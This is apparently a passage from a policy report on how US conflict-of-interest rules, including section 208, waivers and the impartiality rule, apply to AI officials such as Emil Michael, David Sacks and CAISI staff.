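Private stock has no single agreed price either. The latest funding round gives one figure, usually for shares with better rights than those the staff hold. An appraiser may value ordinary shares lower, and an outside buyer may offer a different price. If a buyer pays the official well above what anyone else would, the sale looks like a gift.

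The need for approval also gives the company some power over the official. A CAISI evaluator who needs her old employer's permission to sell depends on the goodwill of a company whose models she may soon test. The company could refuse, which would leave her recused, or do her a favour by arranging a quick sale. Selling before she starts work, on the terms the company offers its other shareholders, would be safer. If she cannot, she can stay recused, ask for a waiver, surrender the shares or give them away.

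### Gifts, donor-advised funds and pledges

An outright gift to a charity ends the official's financial interest once the charity owns the shares, unless she is its officer, director, trustee or employee. She normally owes no capital gains tax on the gift, so she does not need a certificate. But the gift may need the company's approval, as a sale would, and some charities do not accept private stock.

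Giving the shares to her husband or minor child would not help the official, but giving them to an adult brother would, unless he had secretly agreed to give them back.

In a charitable remainder trust, someone receives payments for a number of years and charity gets whatever is left. An official who receives those payments may still gain or lose with the shares while the trust holds them. The ethics agreement of Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversees AI, lets him count a gift to such a trust as divestiture. Independent trustees must run the trust, and he, his wife and his minor children can have no interest in the remainder. The gift ends most of his interest in the assets, but the trust is expected to pay certain taxes on his behalf, so the agreement bars him from matters that would affect its ability or willingness to do so.

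A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor permanently gives the charity money or shares, usually takes a tax deduction, and then recommends which causes should get grants. An official who donates her shares this way no longer owns them, so she probably has no financial interest in them under section 208. Their price still affects how much she can direct to her favourite causes, which may include safety nonprofits, and a sceptical outsider might reasonably care about that. The charity can remove most of the concern by selling the shares immediately.

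A pledge to give later does not end the interest, because the official still owns the shares. Such pledges are common in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which many AI safety researchers belong. A pledge of a fixed sum can also make the official's remaining wealth more sensitive to the share price. Suppose the CAISI evaluator with $4 million in private stock makes a binding promise to give a charity $3 million from the proceeds. If the shares lose a quarter of their value, the charity still gets its $3 million and she loses the entire $1 million she would have kept. Promising three-quarters of the shares instead would avoid this effect, but she would still own all of them until she made the gift.

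### Emil Michael's xAI and Perplexity shares

Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer. Before his confirmation, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked him to sell any holdings that the department's contracts and investment priorities could affect.

In an agreement he signed on 20 March 2025, he promised to sell his Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle stock, and his stakes in more than a dozen private funds, within 90 days of confirmation (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). He kept his shares in Perplexity, an AI search company, and Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, and promised to stay out of matters that affected them. The Pentagon had decided that recusal from matters affecting Cerebras would not substantially limit his ability to do the essential parts of his job.

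The agreement mentions neither xAI nor KQ Partners, the entity through which he held his xAI shares. His general promise to obey section 208 covered the stake, but the agreement set no specific date for selling it.

Stanford Law School's *Emil Michael, JD ’98, Confirmed as Undersecretary of Defense* dates the Senate vote to May 2025, which put the 90-day deadline for his listed sales in August. International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* used his ethics filings to date the xAI sale. The main events ran as follows:

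| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael discloses an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million |
| May 2025 | He takes office |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon picks xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| 18 December 2025 | OGE issues a certificate for the sale of his xAI stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces a deal to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform |
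| 9 January 2026 | He sells the xAI stake for $5 million to $25 million |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| June 2026 | Michael sells Perplexity stock |

He sold the xAI stake for between five and fifty times the value he had disclosed. The forms give values only in broad bands, so his gain could have been as little as $4 million. International Business Times UK put it at $24 million, which is near the top of the possible range. Some of the gain may predate his time in office, since there is no public record of how he valued the shares in March 2025. The buyer's name is not public either.

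Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told reporters that an official who kept AI stock while working on AI would have "a very high chance of violating the criminal statute". The certificate gives this argument some support. OGE should issue one only if a sale is reasonably necessary, so by 18 December OGE had presumably accepted that the stake conflicted with Michael's duties. Michael still owned the stake four days later, when the Pentagon announced its second deal with xAI.

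The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" but did not answer detailed questions. Parnell could be right, because owning the stock while the Pentagon dealt with xAI was not a crime in itself. Michael would have broken section 208 only if he personally took a substantial part in those deals, or in another particular matter affecting xAI, without a waiver or an exemption.

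Outsiders cannot tell whether he did, because officials send recusal statements to their agency's ethics official, who does not have to publish them. Under the rules on eCFR, an official who has made only a general promise to follow the ethics laws does not have to write a recusal statement, and the March agreement contains nothing more specific on xAI. Approval from a Pentagon ethics lawyer protects an official who disclosed all the facts from discipline under the disclosure rules. Prosecutors can still bring a case under a criminal statute, though they may take his good faith into account.

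Painter's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the arrangement than as evidence of a crime. To comply while he held the stake, the official in charge of military AI had to stay out of xAI's contracts and any decision about its competitors that would directly affect xAI, and it is hard to see how he could have done his job under those limits.

Michael's other AI holding drew attention during the dispute with Anthropic. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* that Michael and other officials tried to renegotiate Anthropic's terms as part of a defence deal worth about $200 million. They wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Michael publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar.

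He sold his xAI stake seven weeks before Trump's order against Anthropic. But if he was already renegotiating Anthropic's terms before 9 January, he was bargaining with a direct competitor of xAI while he still owned xAI shares.

He also still owned Perplexity stock. Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons* valued it at $2 million to $10 million, based on the disclosure he made on taking office. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* argued that his investments might give him a reason to steer contracts towards certain AI companies.

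The legal case over Perplexity is weaker than the one over xAI. The decision to cut off Anthropic was clearly a specific-party matter, but Perplexity was not a party to it and had no direct Pentagon contract. Perplexity might have gained from Anthropic's removal because it had an agreement to supply its search engine to all federal agencies, but it might also have lost because it has offered Anthropic's models to its own customers. Section 208 would have barred Michael from taking part only if the decision had a direct and predictable effect on Perplexity, which is far from obvious.

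Gizmodo also pointed out that he had holdings in Tools for Humanity, an identity-checking company linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that OpenAI took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic lost. This is an even weaker case for a conflict of interest because, although the two companies share a leader, a contract for one does not directly change the value of a stake in the other.

ProPublica found a similar timing problem at the Justice Department, where Todd Blanche, the second-highest official, owned at least $159,000 in crypto assets when he shut down investigations into crypto companies in 2025. Michael's influence over AI has meanwhile grown. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes him as a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force who is ready to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate.

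### Profits made while waiting to sell

Section 208 does not limit what officials' investments earn. Even if Michael's xAI stake gained $20 million while he was in office, he could keep the money, provided that he stayed out of matters affecting the company.

Likewise, if the CAISI evaluator's $4 million of stock doubles in the three months before she sells, she keeps the extra $4 million. With a certificate of divestiture, she can also defer tax on the whole gain, including the part she made as an official. If OGE or her agency gives her more time to sell, she also keeps any gains made during that time.

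An official who must sell her shares by a deadline has a reason to wait if she expects the price to rise. Insider-trading law forbids her to sell based on confidential information from her job, but it does not stop her from keeping shares she already owns. An evaluator who learned that her old company's next model was unusually good could wait until the deadline to sell.

Fixing the sale price would remove that incentive. Ian Hogarth accepted a fixed sale price when he took charge of the UK body that became AISI, so he could not profit from a later rise. A US agency could ask for a similar promise in an ethics agreement, perhaps that the official will give any gain made in office to charity. Neither section 208 nor the rules on certificates requires such a promise.

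## Waivers and part-time advisers

An official who wants to keep her shares and still work on matters that affect their value needs a waiver. Ethics lawyers call the two individual kinds (b)(1) and (b)(3) waivers, after the paragraphs of section 208 that create them. Any executive-branch employee can ask for a (b)(1) waiver, but only special government employees who serve on federal advisory committees can get a (b)(3) waiver.

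### How the two waivers work

To get a (b)(1) waiver, an official must describe the matter to the person responsible for appointing her and fully disclose her financial interest in it. That person, or someone with delegated authority, may then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of her service. The decision must come before she works on the matter, so a waiver cannot excuse earlier work.

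The Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers issued pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1)* allows one waiver to cover several matters. The agency may weigh the dollar value of the official's holding, its share of her total assets, the importance of her role, the sensitivity of the matter and the government's need for her in particular, but it may not rely on her good character.

The CAISI evaluator with $4 million of stock in her former employer would be a poor candidate for a waiver, because the stock is nearly all she owns and she would be testing that company's models. CAISI could write a narrower waiver that let her help design tests for the whole industry but barred her from working on her old company's models. Even then, someone would have to sign a statement that the $4 million was not so substantial that it was likely to affect her work.

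A (b)(3) waiver is easier to justify because it is available even when the interest is substantial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*, the appointing official reviews the adviser's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict. If Commerce set up an advisory committee on testing frontier models and wanted a member who had recently trained one, it could argue that it had to accept the conflict to get the expertise, because almost everyone with that experience owns equity in a developer. CAISI could not use the same argument for its evaluator, because she is on its staff and not on a committee.

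The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation and notification regarding waivers* (1996) requires agencies to consult OGE "when practicable", formally or informally, before granting either kind of waiver, and to send OGE a copy of the waiver. OGE can object but cannot stop the agency from signing, so the person who decides whether the conflict matters may be the same person who wanted to hire the official.

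Anyone can ask the agency for a copy of a waiver, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public availability of agency waivers*. The agency may remove anything it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. For (b)(3) waivers, the U.S. Code's *18 USC 208* also limits the description of each holding to the detail required in the adviser's disclosure report. The rule works by request, so people have to suspect that an unposted waiver exists before they can ask for it.

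Agencies had issued more than 250 waivers in Trump's second term by July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026), which drew on an investigation by the news site NOTUS. One of them let an investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission keep shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The commission hid the investigator's name, which no agency had done in the other waivers. Its human resources director found the shares "not so substantial", but Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who read the waiver, said they made up a "significant" part of the investigator's assets. If Holman is right, agencies can interpret "not so substantial" very loosely.

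### The 130-day limit

Most of the argument about waivers for AI officials concerns David Sacks, who was a special government employee. This temporary status is limited to 130 days in any period of 365 consecutive days.

A day counts towards the 130-day limit if the government pays the adviser for it or if she does more than trivial work, according to OGE guidance that Senator Warren's office (2025) cited in a letter to Sacks. Two hours spent negotiating an executive order by email use up a whole day, but confirming the time of a meeting probably does not. Her status depends on how many days the agency expects her to work, so she does not become a regular employee if the agency made an honest underestimate. If the agency plans on 200 days and writes down 130, it has misclassified her from the start.

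Special government employee status relaxes several rules. Unlike regular employees, special government employees may take a private salary for doing their government jobs. Regular employees may not represent private clients before any federal agency. For special government employees, the ban mostly covers specific-party matters they have worked on for the government, and once they have served more than 60 days in a year, it also covers those pending in their own agency. Those who sit on an advisory committee can also get a (b)(3) waiver.

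Section 208 still applies in full, so a part-time adviser who owns shares in a frontier developer needs a waiver or an exemption before she helps write a testing rule.

### Sacks's two waivers

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and became the White House adviser on AI and crypto when Trump took office in January 2025. He agreed to join on the condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Because he was still a general partner, section 208 treated the firm's interests as his own, including the share of each investment that economically belonged to others.

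David Warrington, the White House counsel, issued Sacks's crypto waiver first, on 5 March 2025. The Lever quoted it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for all issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price), but he could not help decide an enforcement case against a single crypto company in which he had a stake.

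The New York Times dates both waivers to March, but Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted the AI waiver memo online on 13 June. The most likely explanation is that Sacks received the AI waiver in March and the public saw it in June. If so, he could work under it for at least ten weeks before anyone outside the government could read the reasons for it.

The two waivers treated his holdings as follows:

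| | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sold, or in the process of sale | More than $200 million held by Sacks and Craft, of which at least $85 million was his | Stakes in Meta, Amazon, xAI and others |
| Kept | Craft's stakes in private crypto companies, and funds that held or might buy digital assets | 11 holdings classed as "A.I. Interests" and hundreds classed as software or hardware |
| Main reason | The private stakes were under 3.8% of his investment assets | The remaining stakes were not substantial, and many of the software companies made little use of AI |

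The crypto figures come from *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) and from Warren's reading of the waiver.

The AI waiver's reasoning about software companies is weak because it relies mainly on what they do now. The White House wrote that many of them did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but added that many were likely to in the future. Much of a start-up's value to a venture capitalist like Sacks lies in what it may become, and his job was to shape the market in which it would grow.

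### Counting the investments that remained

In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks had 708 technology investments, either directly or through Craft. It counted 449 with ties to AI. His filings listed 438 of those as software or hardware companies, although their websites promoted AI products or services. Palantir, for instance, appeared as "software as a service", and 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names.

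The count is good evidence that the official labels were too narrow, but weaker evidence of how much Sacks stood to gain, because nearly every software company advertised some AI feature by late 2025, and 449 tiny stakes could be worth less than one large one. The filings do not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales. The White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a concern. But that percentage depends on which companies the White House counted as potential concerns, and it presumably left out most of the 438.

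Much of the newspaper's account concerns Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Sacks helped loosen limits on its exports and negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, most of them Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. The newspaper suggests that wider use of Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help his investments. This is a weak argument under section 208, because a gain that reaches a start-up only through the growth of the whole industry is not a direct effect. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal.

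The crypto example is closer to what the statute forbids. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins and passed in July 2025. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers and advertised that its service suited the new rules. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, the stake was worth more than $130 million. Craft sold its entire stake in 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Sacks by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

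Hoffman replied that the act contained "no specific benefit for BitGo". Section 208 covers rules for a small class of companies as well as specific-party matters, so his reply isn't enough to show that the section didn't apply. If the provisions he worked on had a direct and predictable effect on companies like BitGo, his legal protection was the March waiver.

Sacks had been in the job for about six weeks before Warrington issued the waiver. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that Sacks stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he had sold the relevant holdings or received a waiver. Outsiders cannot check this without the dates of the sales and a list of what he worked on.

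### "A presidential pardon in advance"

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In her view, they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. She also told NPR (2025) that a waiver this sweeping was "like a presidential pardon in advance".

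The comparison to a pardon is partly right. A valid waiver makes lawful something that would otherwise be a crime, and the White House gave this one to its own adviser. But unlike a pardon, which requires neither reasons nor disclosure, a waiver protects an official only for the matters and interests it covers, and only if he fully disclosed those interests beforehand. Classing Palantir as a software company probably does not invalidate the AI waiver, since the White House still knew that he held an interest in it, but leaving a company out altogether might have.

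Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He may well be right, since AI valuations rose steeply after he sold and, as a special government employee, he could not defer the tax on the sales. But this does not settle whether the investments he kept could have influenced him, because someone can lose money by entering government and still gain from a particular decision.

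He also said that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. OGE has no power to approve a waiver, though it may have advised in his favour. The crypto waiver describes OGE's role as consultation and leaves the decision to "the sound discretion of the agency". In May 2025 Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked OGE whether it had recommended the waiver and whether the White House had consulted it before or after Trump fired its director (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She also asked for the total value of Sacks's investments, which outsiders would need to check the 3.8% figure.

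According to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Warren's office, a bill that Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed would have required OGE to agree before the White House could issue Sacks's waivers. It would also have made his financial disclosure public and kept him out of more matters affecting his investments. Requiring OGE's agreement would do the most to address Clark's objection, but only if the president could not replace an OGE director who refused.

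### A small share of a very large fortune

Both waivers rest on the idea that a holding is unlikely to sway an official if it makes up little of their wealth. Suppose an official has $200 million and keeps 1% of it, or $2 million, in AI companies. That is about 133 times the $15,000 of listed stock that an official may keep while working on a specific-party matter, and 40 times the $50,000 total allowed for rules that affect a whole industry. The exemptions do not apply if the companies are private, as most of Craft's are.

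The idea is still reasonable. Suppose a civil servant has $300,000 in savings, including $15,000 in one developer's stock. If a government decision raises the stock by 10%, she gains $1,500, or 0.5% of her savings. The official with $200 million gains $200,000 from the same rise, which is only 0.1% of his fortune. If people judge a gain by its size relative to what they already have, he has a fifth as much reason to favour the company as she does, and the exemption lets her take part without asking anyone.

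But $200,000 is more than most federal employees earn in a year, and wealthy investors do not usually ignore sums of that size. Venture investments can also rise by far more than 10%, so the current value of a stake in a start-up is a poor guide to what its owner stands to gain from a favourable rule. If the $2 million stake grew tenfold, the official would gain $18 million, or 9% of his original fortune.

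Measuring a stake as a percentage of an official's assets also makes the permitted sum grow with the official's wealth. Sacks is a billionaire, and 3.8% of each $1 billion of investment assets is $38 million. A venture capitalist with $400 million could call a $4 million stake insubstantial because it is 1% of that fortune, but the CAISI evaluator could not say the same of her identical stake, which is nearly everything she has. The test therefore favours rich investors over the engineers whom testing offices most need, even when both own the same number of shares in the same company.

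A rule that helps AI start-ups in general could raise the value of hundreds of Craft's holdings at once, so an agency should judge small stakes together when a matter affects all of them. If the agency published their combined dollar value along with the percentage, readers could judge both. The agency should still consider the percentage, since the regulation allows this and the figure gives some indication of temptation, but it is not enough to justify a waiver for someone who shapes policy for the whole industry.

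### Sacks's days in office

In September 2025 Warren, Stansbury and six other Democratic or allied lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked. He would have reached the 130-day limit on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day from the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days when he did government work.

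This is possible, since two and a half days a week for 52 weeks comes to exactly 130 days. But that schedule leaves no room for government work on his Craft days, and each substantial call or email exchange on such a day would have counted as another day. The lawmakers had no record of his days and did not claim to have proved a breach.

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, about fourteen months after he started. Sacks said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Bose reported for Reuters. The 130 days were not consecutive, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). In a May 2026 letter, Senator Padilla's office (2026) argued that another White House official, director of election security Kurt Olsen, had stayed past his 130-day limit and should leave.

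Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The council is a federal advisory committee, so members who serve as special government employees can get (b)(3) waivers. These waivers suit someone like Zuckerberg, whose Meta stake is too large for an ethics official to call insubstantial. He would need no waiver to advise on science education or basic research, because these are not particular matters. If the council discussed a testing rule for frontier developers, he would have to recuse himself unless the White House certified that its need for his advice outweighed his potential conflict of interest.

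A committee that only advises has less power than a White House czar, which is one reason for the easier test. The difference in power can be small in practice. In June 2026, three months after leaving the White House post, Sacks was still among the people competing to influence the president over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

### Company staff in uniform and on loan

Two newer programmes bring technology company staff into government for limited periods. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four senior technologists as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and serve part-time alongside their civilian careers.

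Reserve officers who are on active duty only for training count as special government employees. They can keep their company salaries and shares, but section 208 covers them while they serve. An OpenAI executive in the unit could teach officers how language models work. Without a waiver, he could not advise the Army on whether to buy OpenAI's models, and he would usually have to stay out of a competitor's bid for the same work. Because an Army unit is not an advisory committee, he would need a (b)(1) waiver to work on either matter, and it would be hard to argue that his equity in OpenAI was insubstantial.

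The US Tech Force takes people for longer. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes it as a scheme to lend agencies private-sector technical talent for one or two years. Someone who works full-time for a year passes 130 days in about six months, so the agency has to treat her as a regular employee from the start. She cannot take a company salary for her government work. Unlike the reservist, she can apply for a certificate of divestiture if she has to sell shares.

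Section 208 does not require members of either group to sell their shares, but an agency can make a sale a condition of hiring. Selling would not be enough for an engineer on leave from a frontier developer, because the company's financial interests would still count as hers.

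## Former and future employers

An evaluator who sells all her shares in her old company no longer has a financial interest in it, but outsiders may still doubt that she can judge it fairly. For this reason, OGE's impartiality rule (5 C.F.R. § 2635.502) may require an official to recuse herself even if she has no money at stake. Breaking the rule can lead to discipline but is not a crime.

### The impartiality test

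The rule, whose full text is in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), applies only to specific-party matters, such as a contract or a test of one company's model. An official working on one of these has to check whether she has a "covered relationship" with a party or with anyone representing a party. She has one with:

- anyone with whom she has, or wants, a business or financial relationship that goes beyond ordinary consumer purchases
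- members of her household, and relatives she is close to
- any organisation that her spouse, parent or child works for or is trying to join
- anyone she worked for in the last year, including as a director, consultant or contractor
- any organisation in which she is an active participant

The rule also covers specific-party matters that would affect the finances of someone in the official's household. A CAISI evaluator who lives with an OpenAI engineer has to consider the engineer's shares before testing an OpenAI model, although section 208 doesn't cover those shares unless the two are married.

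Active participation means something like chairing a committee, speaking for the organisation, helping to direct it or spending a lot of time promoting its programmes. Paying dues or giving money is not enough, so donating a tenth of her salary to safety nonprofits does not give an official a covered relationship with them. Under a note at the end of the rule, her political, religious or moral views do not count either.

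An official who has a covered relationship then judges whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. In one of OGE's examples, a defence official tests avionics made by a contractor that has just hired his adult child for its human resources division. He can conclude that a reasonable person would not question his impartiality, because the child's job is unrelated to avionics. In another example, an engineer resigns as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration. He should not help manage a contract on which the company is a subcontractor, even though he has cut all financial ties to the company.

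Officials have little discretion over whether to take part in matters involving recent employers. Under 2024 guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, officials should not take part in a matter to which a recent employer is a party without telling their agency and getting permission.

The permission comes from a designated official at the agency, who decides whether the government's interest in having her take part outweighs the risk to public confidence. The rule lists six factors:

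1. the nature of the relationship
2. the effect of the matter on the other person's or organisation's finances
3. the importance of her role and how much discretion it gives her
4. the sensitivity of the matter
5. the difficulty of giving the work to someone else
6. any change to her duties that would reduce the doubt

An official's reputation for honesty does not count in deciding whether she must be recused. OGE's closest example to AI testing is a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee who is assigned to an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage he has just left. The commission may have to keep him off the investigation, but it could let him review one of the brokerage's routine filings. CAISI could similarly let a former Anthropic researcher check the paperwork for a test of an Anthropic model but not write up the results.

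Once an agency permits an official to work on a matter despite a tie, she cannot later recuse herself over that tie, even if the work becomes controversial. The agency has to put the permission in writing only if she asks, so outsiders have even less to check than with a section 208 waiver.

Officials can use the same process for ties that are not on the list. OGE gives the example of a defence official who leads the testing of a jet engine while his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. He has no covered relationship with his friend but could still conclude that he should step aside. Such friendships are probably common among AI researchers, who move between a few companies, universities and nonprofits. But under the rule, the agency's designated official can start a review uninvited only for the listed ties. An official must raise a friendship herself, although a supervisor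 can always reassign the work.

### One year, and only named parties

An official's covered relationship with a former employer lasts for one year after she leaves that job, regardless of when she joins the government. If she leaves a developer in February and starts at CAISI in April, the relationship ends ten months after she starts. If she takes a year off between the two jobs, she never has a covered relationship with the developer. The relationship lasts longer if the company still owes her a bonus or severance payment.

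A former job does not bar an official from working on an industry-wide rule, even on her first day in government. In OGE's example, a Labor Department employee may help draft safety legislation for all employers of five or more people, although it will raise costs at the large corporation where the employee's spouse works. The reasoning is probably that a general rule is a poor way to favour one company, and that the government needs people who know an industry to write rules for it.

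That reasoning is sound for a law that covers millions of employers but much weaker for a rule that covers five or six AI developers. Suppose a former employee of one developer drafts a testing rule and sets its computing threshold just above what her old company uses. Her choice greatly benefits the company, but the impartiality rule does not apply, and neither does Section 208 if she has sold her shares.

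### Three recruits

The table applies the rule to three people in their first year after leaving a job. None of them has any remaining financial ties.

| Task | Left a developer and sold all her stock | Left a safety nonprofit that evaluates models under contract | Left a safety nonprofit whose funder owns part of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that developer's model | Needs permission | Usually may take part | May take part |
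| Choose a CAISI contractor when her old employer is bidding | Needs permission | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Draft a rule for all frontier developers | May take part | May take part | May take part |

The first recruit is the CAISI evaluator who had $4 million of stock and has since sold it. The sale helps her most with tests of rivals' models, since section 208 barred her from most of them while she owned the stock. The impartiality rule lets her do them all, because her former employer is not a party to a test of another company's model.

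The second recruit worked for a nonprofit that developers hire to evaluate their models. She has a covered relationship with the nonprofit but usually not with its clients, because she did not work for them herself. If she had also consulted independently for a developer, she would have a covered relationship with that developer too.

If the nonprofit presents a developer's safety case to CAISI, it may be representing a party, and she would then need permission to work on the test. If CAISI tests a model she evaluated in her old job, she may be checking her own conclusions. No listed relationship covers that, but a reasonable person might well object, so she should raise it.

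The third recruit's employer depends on a funder that owns part of a developer. Ben Buchanan was in a similar position when he joined the Biden administration in 2021 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, which supplied almost all its funding. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

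Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan and the government reimbursed the university, so Georgetown was still his employer and section 208 treated its financial interests as his. But he did not work for Open Philanthropy, so the rule gave him no covered relationship with it, or with Moskovitz or Anthropic. The same is true of the third recruit, so she can test the developer's model on her first day. A grant paid directly to her would be a closer tie.

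If the law counted every link between an employer and its donors' investments, hardly anyone from a research organisation could work on AI in government. Universities and charities have many donors, the donors have many investments, and staff often know nothing about them. The strongest case for extending the rules to an employer's funders is when a single funder dominates, as at CSET. Staff there know who pays for their work, and may expect to depend on the same funder again. An official from such an employer can ask for a decision under the provision for unlisted ties, but she has to ask only if she herself is concerned.

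### The two-year pledge

Until January 2025, political appointees faced a longer recusal period under the ethics pledge required by President Biden's Executive Order 13989. The Office of Government Ethics explained that the pledge barred an appointee for two years from any particular matter to which a former employer was a party. The ban covered most employers from the two years before the appointment, as well as former clients.

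The two years ran from the date of appointment. An appointee who left a developer in February 2026 and took office in April would have had to stay out of matters involving the developer's contracts and tests until April 2028. Under the impartiality rule alone, her recusal ends in February 2027.

For appointees who had been registered lobbyists, the pledge also covered general rules. They could not work on the "specific issue area" they had lobbied on, which OGE interpreted to include matters of general applicability. For example, someone who had lobbied on testing rules for an AI developer could not write those rules after joining the government.

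President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. He had issued his own ethics pledge in 2017 but did not this time, the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order* reported. PolitiFact still found no replacement in February 2026, and the White House did not say whether it planned one.

Only political appointees signed the pledge, so its loss doesn't affect most of the staff who test models. It matters more for the people who supervise them and decide what to do with the results.

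### Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns to run CAISI. He seems to have lost the post because of a former job, but accounts differ on why he lost it and whether he had started.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described Burns as reportedly pushed out after four days on the job. An Associated Press story on ABC News also reported that the government hired and fired a director within days. Mitchell, citing unnamed sources, reported that Commerce picked Fall while Burns was still in onboarding. Her article originally described Burns as leaving CAISI, and a note at the end records the change. Both versions could be true, since most people are still in onboarding four days into a federal job.

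The reason for Burns's removal is less clear. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the administration. Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification in an August letter, writing that many people blamed hostility towards Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

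The Post's explanation is more convincing, because Commerce gave no reason. But it is odd that the White House didn't already know about the job, since it was on Burns's LinkedIn profile.

The impartiality rule would have required much less than removal. Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024 and would have had a covered relationship with it for a year after resigning, probably until spring 2027. He had presumably left OpenAI by December 2024, too long ago to create a covered relationship. He would have needed permission to work on tests of Anthropic's models or negotiate with the company, but he could have dealt with every other developer and helped write general testing standards. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentions any Anthropic stock, but if Burns still owned some, section 208 would have kept him out of much more.

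In May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Judging by the number of agreements, recusal from Anthropic matters would have covered about a fifth of CAISI's work with these developers. It would have covered a smaller share of CAISI's work overall, because the centre also evaluates Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and those from DeepSeek, and has asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. Anthropic might still count as a party in some of that other work, for example if a report compared a Chinese model with Claude.

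A fifth probably understates what the director would have missed, because Anthropic was at the centre of that year's disputes. CAISI renegotiated its agreement with the company in the spring, and in June Commerce put export controls on Mythos and Fable. A recused director could not have supervised a deputy's work on these matters, so the deputy would have had to report to someone else on Anthropic, most obviously NIST's director. That would have been awkward but workable, and the agency could also have given Burns permission to do some of the work.

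If Biden's pledge had still been in force and applied to the post, Burns would have had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic until April 2028. The pledge might also have covered OpenAI, depending on when he left. Appointing a director who could not deal with two of the five developers for two years would have been much harder to justify.

The administration was free to prefer someone else, and it had a fair argument for wanting a director who could deal with Anthropic, but the impartiality rule did not require it to drop Burns. Emil Michael kept his xAI shares for about eight months at the Pentagon while the department did business with xAI. The law treats shares as a more serious tie than a former job, yet Michael kept his position and Burns was dropped.

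### Looking for the next job

The rules on future employers are stricter than the rules on former ones, probably because an official can still win or lose a future job. Subpart F of OGE's standards of conduct applies once an official is "seeking employment", which can happen long before anyone makes an offer. An official meets this test if she discusses a job with a company, sends it her CV, or answers a recruiter with anything other than a rejection, even if she only tells the recruiter to try again in the autumn. Asking for an application form does not count as seeking employment.

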